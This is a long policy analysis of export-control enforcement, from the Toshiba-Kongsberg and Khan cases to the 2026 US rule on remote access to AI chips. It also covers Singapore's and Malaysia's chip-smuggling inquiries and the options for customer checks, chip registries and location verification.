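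The machine-tool case was much clearer. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in 1988. Company officials had admitted falsifying documents and trying to hide the violation from investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Congress passed sanctions against Toshiba and Kongsberg that August.

### What officials gained by waiting, and what it cost

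Watching a smuggler can produce evidence that an early arrest would not. Customs let Pervez keep negotiating for steel, and by the time of his trial prosecutors had letters, recorded conversations and a notebook that mentioned a nuclear plant. The operation had an end point, and the steel stayed in the United States.

If Lubbers's account is right, the surveillance of Khan had no such limit. An arrest in 1975 might have stopped him from taking the centrifuge designs home, or at least deprived Pakistan of the man who understood them. By 1986 an arrest would have achieved much less, because Pakistan had its own enrichment plant. The CIA may have learned a great deal about Khan's suppliers in between, but the public record does not show what it learned or whether that stopped any sales.

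Henderson's case shows a different difficulty with waiting. An informant inside an exporting company can usually report only while the company keeps its customer, so the agency that runs the informant has a reason to tolerate the exports. Henderson gave Britain years of information about Iraqi purchasing, but Britain also let Iraq have the machine tools. The prosecution then exposed him. If Customs had known he was an informant before it arrested him, it could at least have considered whether the case was likely to fail.

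Foreign policy was the main reason for playing down Pakistan's nuclear work. Reagan's advisers had a lot at stake in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops began to withdraw in May 1988. Whether that justified tolerating Pakistan's bomb programme was a political judgment that Congress could not make properly without accurate information. The harsh penalty in the Solarz amendment may have made candour harder, because officials have a strong reason to keep doubting a fact if admitting it will end an important programme. Representative James Leach argued at the time that the law put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable, and he suggested intermediate penalties such as a partial cut in aid.

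The delay in the Toshiba case probably did less harm than the dispute over it suggested. Kumagai did not write to CoCom until about a year after the last of the eight machines was running, so a faster inquiry could not have stopped those deliveries. It might have ended the maintenance and spare parts promised for the original four machines and stopped some of Kongsberg's later sales. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range to be much use. A Norwegian defence researcher who had advised his government on the case said the Americans had exaggerated the consequences.

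### Which reforms lasted

On the day the Scott Report came out, the British government published a list of changes it had already made, many of them years earlier. According to the Cabinet Office's *Improvements in Intelligence Handling* (1996), GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, was by then including the names of people and organisations in its reports "as appropriate". Previously, officials had to ask for the names, so they needed to know there was something to ask about. Customs had set up a team of investigators cleared to read intelligence, and the trade department was delivering reports to cleared officials at every level.

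These changes addressed the failures Scott described, but the list was the government's own account and did not measure whether the changes worked. The phrase "as appropriate" also left GCHQ free to withhold a name. Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely the agencies still follow these practices.

The government acknowledged in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament's debates, that Scott had criticised Britain's continued use of a 1939 emergency law to control exports. Parliament replaced that law with the Export Control Act 2002, which is still in force. In December 1996 the government also said it would stop claiming immunity for whole classes of documents and would claim it only where disclosure would cause real damage.

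Pakistan promised the United States in 1987 that it would tighten its purchasing rules, but the US embassy soon reported a "roadblock" in obtaining them. Pakistan later supplied some documents, whose details remain secret. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most American aid stopped. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998.

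Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, promised better inspections, new penalties for breaking CoCom's rules and more time to prosecute offenders. Japan strengthened its export control law in 1987, and the police official who had complained about MITI said that the ministry had become "very cooperative". In July of that year, all of CoCom's members agreed to improve licensing and enforcement, according to a US government paper released by the CIA. Japan's strengthened law outlasted CoCom, which its members dissolved in March 1994 after the Cold War ended. The allies thereby lost the forum in which the United States had confronted Japan and Norway with its evidence.

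## Sharing with foreign governments

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree on lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods that each will control. CoCom's members could veto one another's sales to communist countries, but each Wassenaar member makes its own licensing decisions. Singapore and Malaysia, which appear in several of the recent chip cases, are not members, so the United States has to work with them outside the arrangement.

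### What each side needs

A government that controls an export needs to know what happened to the goods after they arrived. For servers sent to Malaysia, BIS would want Malaysian records of any that were re-exported, the names of the buyer's owners and permission to inspect the data centre. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, former senior BIS official Matt Borman said the bureau gained real expertise on licensed goods leaving the United States only in George W. Bush's second term. It still lacks complete information about what leaves other countries. Borman also said exporters use only about half of the licences they receive, so a licence is weak evidence that a shipment took place.

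A transit state needs to know which companies to investigate, and it needs evidence that its own courts will accept. Police can start an investigation from a tip, but to convict someone of lying about a shipment, a Singapore prosecutor may need the order form, a witness from the supplier and a record of where the goods went, and much of that is in the United States or Malaysia. Governments usually obtain such evidence through mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one country's justice authorities to another's. A request can take months, and many countries help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. Lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore even if breaking an American export rule is not.

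US secrecy rules for intelligence and licence files also limit what the US government can share with other governments. Grand jury material is secret too, but a court can allow US prosecutors to give it to a foreign prosecutor for a criminal investigation.

### The channels

| Channel | What governments exchange | How fast | Whether it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Notices of refused licences | Within 60 days for sensitive dual-use goods, twice a year for the rest | Members agree to send notices but need not follow another member's refusal | Singapore, Malaysia and China are outside it |
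| European Union | Notices of refused licences, and consultation about similar sales | 10 working days to answer a consultation | A member must consult before approving, but may then approve | It covers only EU members' licences |
| Coalition against Russia | Similar controls, a common list of goods and trade data | No common deadline | Each government relies on its own law | Traders can use countries outside it |
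| Enforcement groups of close allies | Leads, methods and guidance for companies | No published deadline | No | They leave out the main transit states for chips |
| Trade agreements with the United States | Promises to align controls and cooperate on enforcement | Depends on the agreement | Yes, within the agreement's terms | The partner may lack the law or the political will |
| BIS officers abroad | What an inspector sees at the buyer's site | Depends on access | The host government can refuse | There are few officers |

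After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nearly 40 governments formed a coalition and adopted similar export controls. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan then drew up the Common High Priority List, which contains 50 customs codes for goods that Russia wants for its weapons. Because the list is public, a bank in Turkey or a customs officer in Kazakhstan can look for the same goods as an investigator in Washington. But each code covers a broad type of product. The code for processors, for example, includes both Nvidia AI chips and ordinary ones, so a similar list for AI chips would flag much lawful trade. Traders in countries outside the coalition also kept supplying Russia.

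Smaller groups can exchange more sensitive material. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already shared intelligence, formed the Export Enforcement Five. In April 2024, according to GAO, the U.S. Commerce and Justice departments formed the Disruptive Technology Protection Network with Japan and South Korea to share more information and prevent illicit technology transfers. Neither group includes Singapore or Malaysia. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many investigations either group has helped.

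The United States has also begun writing export controls into trade deals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its new reciprocal trade agreements require the other country to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. Borman pointed out that governments had historically kept national security out of trade talks, and he warned that negotiated controls could be weaker than the original proposals. BIS can also reward countries for aligning. Since 2024, exporters have been able to send some advanced chipmaking equipment without a licence to countries that apply equivalent controls.

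### How one government can approve a sale that another refused

Suppose that on March 1 BIS refuses to license the export of a sensitive machine to a Malaysian company because it found that the company's director also runs a trading firm in Shenzhen. The company then orders a similar machine from a manufacturer in Japan. Under Wassenaar's rules, the United States should notify the other members of the refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. Japan could therefore issue a licence on April 1 before receiving the notice, even if both governments followed the rules.

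For less sensitive goods on the dual-use list, Wassenaar members report refusals only in a summary twice a year. An American exporter that expects a refusal can also withdraw its application, which leaves no refusal to report. Even a prompt notice may not help if the buyer tries again through a new company with a different name. Singapore is not a member, so its government receives no Wassenaar notice if the buyer turns to a distributor there.

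This system covers AI chips poorly. The United States added its main controls on them in October 2022 without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree, and the duty to notify covers only goods on the agreed list. The United States may therefore never notify the other members when it refuses to license Nvidia processors.

Even if Japan receives the notice in time, it can approve the sale. For sensitive goods, a member that approves essentially the same transaction within three years of another member's refusal should tell the others, but it also has 60 days to do so, and the machine may have shipped by then.

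The European Union has a stricter procedure. Before a member state grants a licence, it must check whether another member has refused one for a similar item and the same buyer. If so, it must consult the government that refused, which has 10 working days to say whether it considers the transactions essentially identical. A failure to reply within that time counts as a no. The state considering the licence may still grant it after the consultation, but must explain its decision to the other members. The procedure should prevent most accidental approvals within the EU, although it does not force governments to agree about the risk.

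### Inspections abroad

BIS can make an end-use check without another government's records, but that government has to tolerate the visit. The agency has very few people to make these visits. According to a 2025 House bill (Congress.wiki, 2025), BIS has 11 export control officers abroad, some covering several countries, and they made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks in 2025. If there were 11 of them all year, each averaged nearly 150 checks. The bill would place at least 20 officers at embassies and consulates under a five-year programme. The 25 overseas officials that Kessler counted in July 2026 may not all be export control officers.

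China limits these checks more than most countries. Under a 2004 understanding, BIS has to arrange each visit through China's commerce ministry, whose officials accompany the inspectors. In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy meant to discourage refusals. If a host government did not allow a check within 60 days of the request, BIS would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks, and moved several Russian companies from it to the Entity List.

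The number of post-shipment checks that BIS made or planned in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The threat of listing probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in that period, which would have made visits easier anyway. The number of checks fell to 174 in 2024.

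The policy can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, because a Chinese importer cannot order its government to admit an American inspector. According to the House bill, inconclusive checks can also lead BIS to put people on watch lists by mistake. But if BIS could never act on a blocked check, any government could protect a smuggler by delaying the visit.

Even after the increase, the checks covered very little of the trade. The auditors counted 642 checks over five years, or about one for every 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong. Of these, 99 were still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the bureau's watch list, so a later licence application from the same buyer might not have been flagged.

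BIS managers learned of the overdue checks from auditors at the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, because the case system does not send reminders, a problem China did not cause. BIS accepted the office's recommendations and added the missing names to the watch list, opened investigative leads, or did both.

A visiting officer can count servers and ask questions but has no police powers in the host country, which is one reason to involve local police. When BIS checked Megaspeed's site in June 2025, the Singapore police could take Alice Huang's passport, but BIS could not.

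### Singapore's fraud cases

On February 1, 2025, after reports that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore, the country's trade ministry repeated Nvidia's statement that it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products there. Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but according to CNA's *DeepSeek-Nvidia chips*, the company recorded sales by billing address and shipped few goods to Singapore. This reasonably explained the revenue figure but could not rule out a dishonest distributor. On February 26, police and customs officers raided 22 locations.

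Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, insisted that it was independent of American export controls. Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, but not those that one country imposes alone. Prosecutors instead charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers.

The case has grown slowly since then. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim with conspiring with two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, to mislead Dell. They allegedly told Dell that the company Aperia International would be the end user of the servers (Yong, 2026). In July the Singapore Police Force announced further charges, including money laundering, and the first charges against companies (*Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges*, 2026).

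Prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on November 13, along with two companies where he held senior posts. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* says the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The companies allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from fraud. The servers were worth more than $100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which adds that the authorities do not claim every server contained Nvidia chips. Five people and six companies now face charges. The cases are pending, and Shi's case returns to court on January 4, 2027.

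Fraud charges let Singapore act without enforcing American law, and they may be easier to prove than smuggling. If Aperia told Dell that it would use the servers itself and then sold them, its statement was false wherever they ended up. The Megaspeed inquiry, by contrast, depended on where the servers went after Malaysia, which records in Singapore could not show.

That difference may help explain why one inquiry has produced charges and the other has not. In February 2026, police concluded they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

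### What Washington told Singapore

Singapore says it first learned that the United States was interested in Megaspeed on the day of the June 2025 check. If the report of an earlier American warning is right, the warning may have gone to a Singaporean agency that did not tell the police.

In April 2026, a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether Washington had told the government about any local involvement in the scheme alleged in the March indictment in the Super Micro case. Shanmugam replied that the United States had not approached Singapore to share such information, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). American prosecutors may have had nothing to share about Singapore, since, as far as the public record shows, the indictment concerned a company elsewhere in Southeast Asia. They also had reason to keep the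 investigation secret before the arrests, but less reason afterwards, when Singapore was still asking for help with Super Micro's records.

Singapore and the United States discussed Megaspeed in Washington in mid-November. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the two governments were working on a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement". He also said that when Singapore had requested information earlier, "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Neither government has published details of the arrangement. Wong's description suggests that Singapore would help identify end users and check documents, and leave any punishment under American export rules to the United States. This would not by itself give Singapore's prosecutors the supplier records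 they have been requesting.

### Malaysia's missing records

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American chips or move them through the country, though one report of a minister's remarks dates the rule to July 2026. Data centres do not have to identify their end users until Malaysia introduces new disclosure rules, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

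An exit permit requirement catches only exporters who apply for a permit or whose crates customs officers open. If officials do not know that 400 servers arrived at a data centre, they will not notice when 300 of them disappear. Customs receives import declarations, but the ordinary customs codes on them do not identify the chip inside a server.

The government's statements about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, show that it had little information and was unsure of its legal powers. On November 10, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said he could not see which law to use if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. On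 November 13 his ministry said it had not cleared anyone and was asking customs whether any chips had left the country.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Yet Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked both countries for information about servers sent to Malaysia, because it had "no visibility beyond our borders", CNA reported. Singapore's request may have gone between police forces, or concerned Aperia's servers rather than Megaspeed's. An informal request can leave senior officials believing that nobody has asked for help.

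By December 1, Johari was asking Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia's government wants to list the companies in a public registry and monitor whether their equipment leaves.

BIS would struggle to compile such a list. It has no licence applications for many of the earlier sales. Export declarations are confidential and may not name the Malaysian buyer. Nvidia could list its direct customers, but not every company that bought a server from a distributor. A public registry would also make American officials more reluctant to include a name they had learned from intelligence. The new licence requirement should produce better records of future sales, and BIS could agree with Malaysia on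 how to share them.

Malaysia also plans to collect more information itself. Data centres would have to declare their electricity consumption and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) they import, but only for chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). In late November the ministry did not yet have details about the operators' Chinese customers and was still asking Washington to clarify the American rule. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some only rent out space and power, so they may not know who uses the computers. The government expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027.

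A physical count of Megaspeed's GPUs would help in the meantime. The company says its outside lawyers will make a complete inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It has not said how many GPUs it owns. If both governments could compare the serial numbers with suppliers' records, they could identify missing chips without settling who had asked whom for evidence.

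### The transit states' objections

Singapore and Malaysia both say they will enforce their own laws. In Malaysia's parliament, the opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked whether the country's trade agreement with the United States would require Malaysia to sanction China, which accounted for 17.7 percent of Malaysian trade in 2025. The trade ministry had said earlier that Malaysia would have to act only on matters of shared concern. But according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, that assurance was about Article 5.1, on import restrictions, and Article 5.2 covers alignment with US export controls.

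American rules also apply to chips after they leave the United States. A Malaysian data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China now needs an American licence, even if Malaysian law allows the service. Johari accepts that operators have to follow US rules if they want the most advanced American chips. The rules therefore resemble a condition of sale, but a small country with no other supplier of equivalent chips has little power to negotiate it.

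Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and people in the industry estimate that about half of its data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that growth could be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 in the worst case, with six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. That loss would be modest for the whole economy, but individual companies could suffer more. YTL Power, which has a large data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value in the week the scandal broke, before any authority had accused it of wrongdoing.

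The complaint about evidence is the most practical one. Malaysia cannot reasonably raid a company just because American officials have described a suspicion to a newspaper, and a court would want more evidence. But much of the missing evidence is in Malaysian warehouses, data centres and customs files, which BIS cannot search. Neither government will make much progress if each waits for the other's evidence. Singapore avoided part of this problem by opening an investigation on a tip and looking for offences under its own law, much as Norway's police built their own case against Kongsberg from American information. Malaysia could do the same with its export permit rule, and the United States could help by sending a few company names and serial numbers it already has from unclassified sources.

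## What governments learn from data centres and cloud companies

A full count of the servers in Malaysia would show whether any had left the country, but not who was using them. A company in Shenzhen can rent processors in Johor without moving any hardware. It signs a contract, receives login details, uploads its data and code over an encrypted connection, and downloads the results, which may include a trained AI model. Customs has nothing to record, and the export declaration for the servers names whoever bought them, perhaps two years before the Shenzhen company became a customer.

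Several firms may stand between the chips and the person using them. One might own the building, another might own the servers, and a third might resell time on the servers. The building's owner knows how much electricity the machines use, but only the reseller knows whose name is on the account, and that may be the name of a subsidiary in Singapore.

For several years, renting advanced chips in third countries to companies headquartered in China appeared to be lawful. In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say that the ban covered renting the chips to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

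### Earlier attempts to collect the information

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any AI training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical peak, would take about 12 days to reach the training-run threshold, so the order mostly affected a few very large developers. In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

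A separate proposal in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns it. It would also have required them to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized the proposal by the time Biden left office. The proposal would not have covered a Singapore-owned company such as Megaspeed unless that company was reselling an American provider's service.

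The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made some chip sales conditional on promises about how the chips would be used. According to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule combined new controls on chips with exceptions for buyers in countries that BIS considered safe. Under one exception, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a group of 18 approved destinations, even by renting out access to them. For orders above 253 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, some operators with advance approval also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building data centres in new ones.

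BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so these duties never became a regular source of information. Its May 2026 guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies restated an existing licence requirement, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates to November 2023. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

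### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, November 19, and the bureau will consider comments afterwards. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The new rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and replaces it with two main controls.

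The first applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to such a data centre if the supplier knows that it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power.

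The control applies to how chips are used, so it can cover a data centre that changes its customers after the chips arrive. BIS treats such a change as a transfer within the country, which needs its permission. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm WilmerHale, an operator can be required to get this permission even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers about this requirement.

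The control can also apply when a customer uses an intermediary. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it covers a Singapore company with no Chinese owner that rents the chips and trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The main exception is for computing power that customers use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products on a shopping site, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

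Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers and keep records of what they learn. These checks should cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is easy to judge, but a Singapore company with a large Chinese shareholder is harder. Holland & Knight reads the rule as requiring suppliers to consider control as well as ownership.

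If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume the supplier knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight and WilmerHale. National Law Review (2026) instead describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. A cautious supplier would hold the shipment under either reading.

The second control requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. When deciding on these licences, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Malaysia's answers to American requests for records could therefore affect how many chips its data centres can buy. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and further chip controls.

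The Commerce Secretary can add to the five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts, so he is the only person the Commerce Secretary must consult. The rule does not require consulting Defense or Treasury.

Chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the second control if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report lists the companies in the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month.

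These reports should help BIS see where American cloud companies are building in Southeast Asia. But they cover sales to the buyers BIS apparently considers least risky, and they record who received the hardware rather than who later rented it. The National Law Review does not list serial numbers among the reports' contents, so an inspector who found a suspicious chip might be unable to match it to a particular sale.

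### Who receives the information

The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Most of the information about who rents the chips goes to the supplier, and BIS sees it only on request or when someone applies for a licence.

| Record | Who supplies it | Who receives it | Who else in the US government may see it |
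|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | The supplier or the data centre | BIS | Defense, Energy and State, for the types of case they review |
| Monthly report on exempt sales | The supplier | BIS | Enforcement agencies if it is relevant to their work, and others case by case |
| Notice about a recommendation system | The supplier | BIS | The same agencies as for monthly reports |
| Details of a data centre's customer checks | The data centre | The supplier | BIS on request, and then other agencies under the same rules |

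The last column follows from ECRA's sharing clause and the ordinary licensing procedure. The law firms' summaries list BIS as the recipient of the monthly reports but don't specify an office within it. The office matters because licensing officers and enforcement analysts do different work. Neither group could identify a site with more chips than it can power unless it had the electricity figures that Malaysia plans to collect.

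BIS could soon receive more useful records. Any data centre that was already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue. If the operators comply, their applications will give BIS something close to a list of the largest overseas sites with Chinese customers. But WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

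The deadline is also short, given how long BIS takes to review applications. An operator could apply promptly, tell BIS everything about its customers and still have no licence when it needs one.

### Why BIS named other authors

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. BIS still issued the rule in Kessler's name.

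Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented and said it might indicate a breakdown in coordination. His comments appear in UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. WilmerHale sees the statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The statement came two days after Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and said he understood "both sides of it". The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported by August, before the quarrel, that a small group in the administration was working on a rule.

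The episode could count as a success for coordination, since other agencies got a rule published that Commerce might not have written itself. But BIS has to run the rule for years, answering exporters' questions, reviewing applications and reading the monthly reports, and its staff may find that harder when the people who wrote it work elsewhere. Treasury helped write the reporting requirement but has no assured access to the reports, even though its bank records could help show whether a customer's declared owner is really paying the bill.

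### How a customer can stay below the threshold

TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750 from TechCrunch.

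WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and says the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. The amount allowed is still enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for China. A set of 758 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months.

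The threshold applies to all restricted customers combined, whether at one data centre or across several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one pool of chips between two buildings.

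A customer can still divide its business between cloud companies. Suppose a Chinese AI developer rents 5,000,000 TPP, or about 316 H100s, from each of three unconnected providers in Malaysia, Japan and Norway. If the providers have no other restricted customers, each is 7,000,000 TPP below the threshold and has no breach to report. But the developer has 15,000,000 TPP in total, or about 947 H100s, which is a quarter more than the threshold.

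The developer would also need sites with at least 10,000,000 TPP each, or about 632 H100s, because BIS says that an older rule already requires a licence if one restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site of that size is small for a commercial data centre.

Training one model across three distant sites is harder than training it in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the connections between sites are slow. The developer could avoid this by using each site for a different experiment or for running finished models. If it connected the three sites for one training run, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but the providers might not know about one another.

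Only a body that combined the three providers' records would see the total. Hit/no-hit matching could show that the same customer was on all three lists, but someone would still have to add up the amounts. If the developer used three shell companies with different owners on paper, even the combined records would show three small customers. The rule neither assigns anyone to combine the records nor limits one customer's total across unlinked sites.

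### Customer checks, registries and location checks

A chip registry would record the owner and declared location of every advanced chip, and each resale would require a new entry. Location verification would check whether each chip was at its declared location. Neither would identify the developer in the last example, because the chips it rented never moved.

| Method | What it reveals | To whom | How someone could evade it |
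|---|---|---|---|
| Customer check | Who rents the chips, who owns that company and how much it uses | The cloud company, and others that obtain its records | Shell companies, false owners or several small contracts |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Whoever runs the registry | Unreported resales or false serial numbers |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Whoever runs the check | Disconnecting the chip or stealing its secret key |

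Customer checks are the only one of these methods aimed at remote use, but they depend on companies that lose money if they turn a customer away. The Bureau of Industry and Security has started to rely on them even for sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires buyers of some chips to have customer checks that guard against unauthorised remote access. An independent auditor could test these checks by comparing a sample of accounts with payment records and company registers.

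A registry would be most useful to inspectors. Suppose it lists 1,000 chips at a site, but the owner has secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who chose 30 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have about a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. That assumes nobody can fake the serial numbers. The conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly swapped labels, so the inspector should read each number electronically from the chip.

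Location verification uses a chip's response time to work out how far away it could be. A server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

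A busy network can delay a chip's reply, and some data centres keep their machines off the public internet for security, so neither a slow reply nor silence proves that a chip has moved. A thief who extracted a chip's key could also use it to reply from Singapore while the chip was in Shenzhen. Even so, if a hundred chips stopped replying in the same week, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. The proposed Chip Security Act would make some form of location verification compulsory. Nvidia has developed software that can show owners where their chips are, but installing it is optional.

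### Objections and replies

Customer records can reveal a company's plans. A drug maker's rivals would like to know if it had just tripled its rented computing power, and a foreign customer may not want the US government to have such information either. Governments could reduce the risk by collecting customers' names, owners and amounts of computing power, but not their data or code. The threshold of 758 H100s also helps, because no ordinary user rents that many. ECRA's confidentiality clause keeps information BIS receives from the public, but it does not stop US officials from using that information, which is the foreign customer's main worry.

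Suppliers also object that they cannot verify what a distant data centre tells them, and that they may lose sales to less careful rivals. BIS has partly addressed the concern about rivals by applying the same duty to every supplier of controlled chips, including those that put the chips into foreign-made servers. The objection about verification is stronger, because a supplier can ask who owns a customer but cannot force the customer to show its share register, and Chinese law restricts what companies in China can give to foreign law-enforcement agencies.

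Nvidia has argued that building a remote "kill switch" or secret access into its chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A location check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it does not need a kill switch. But foreign buyers may not believe that the chip does nothing more, and some may prefer Chinese chips for that reason.

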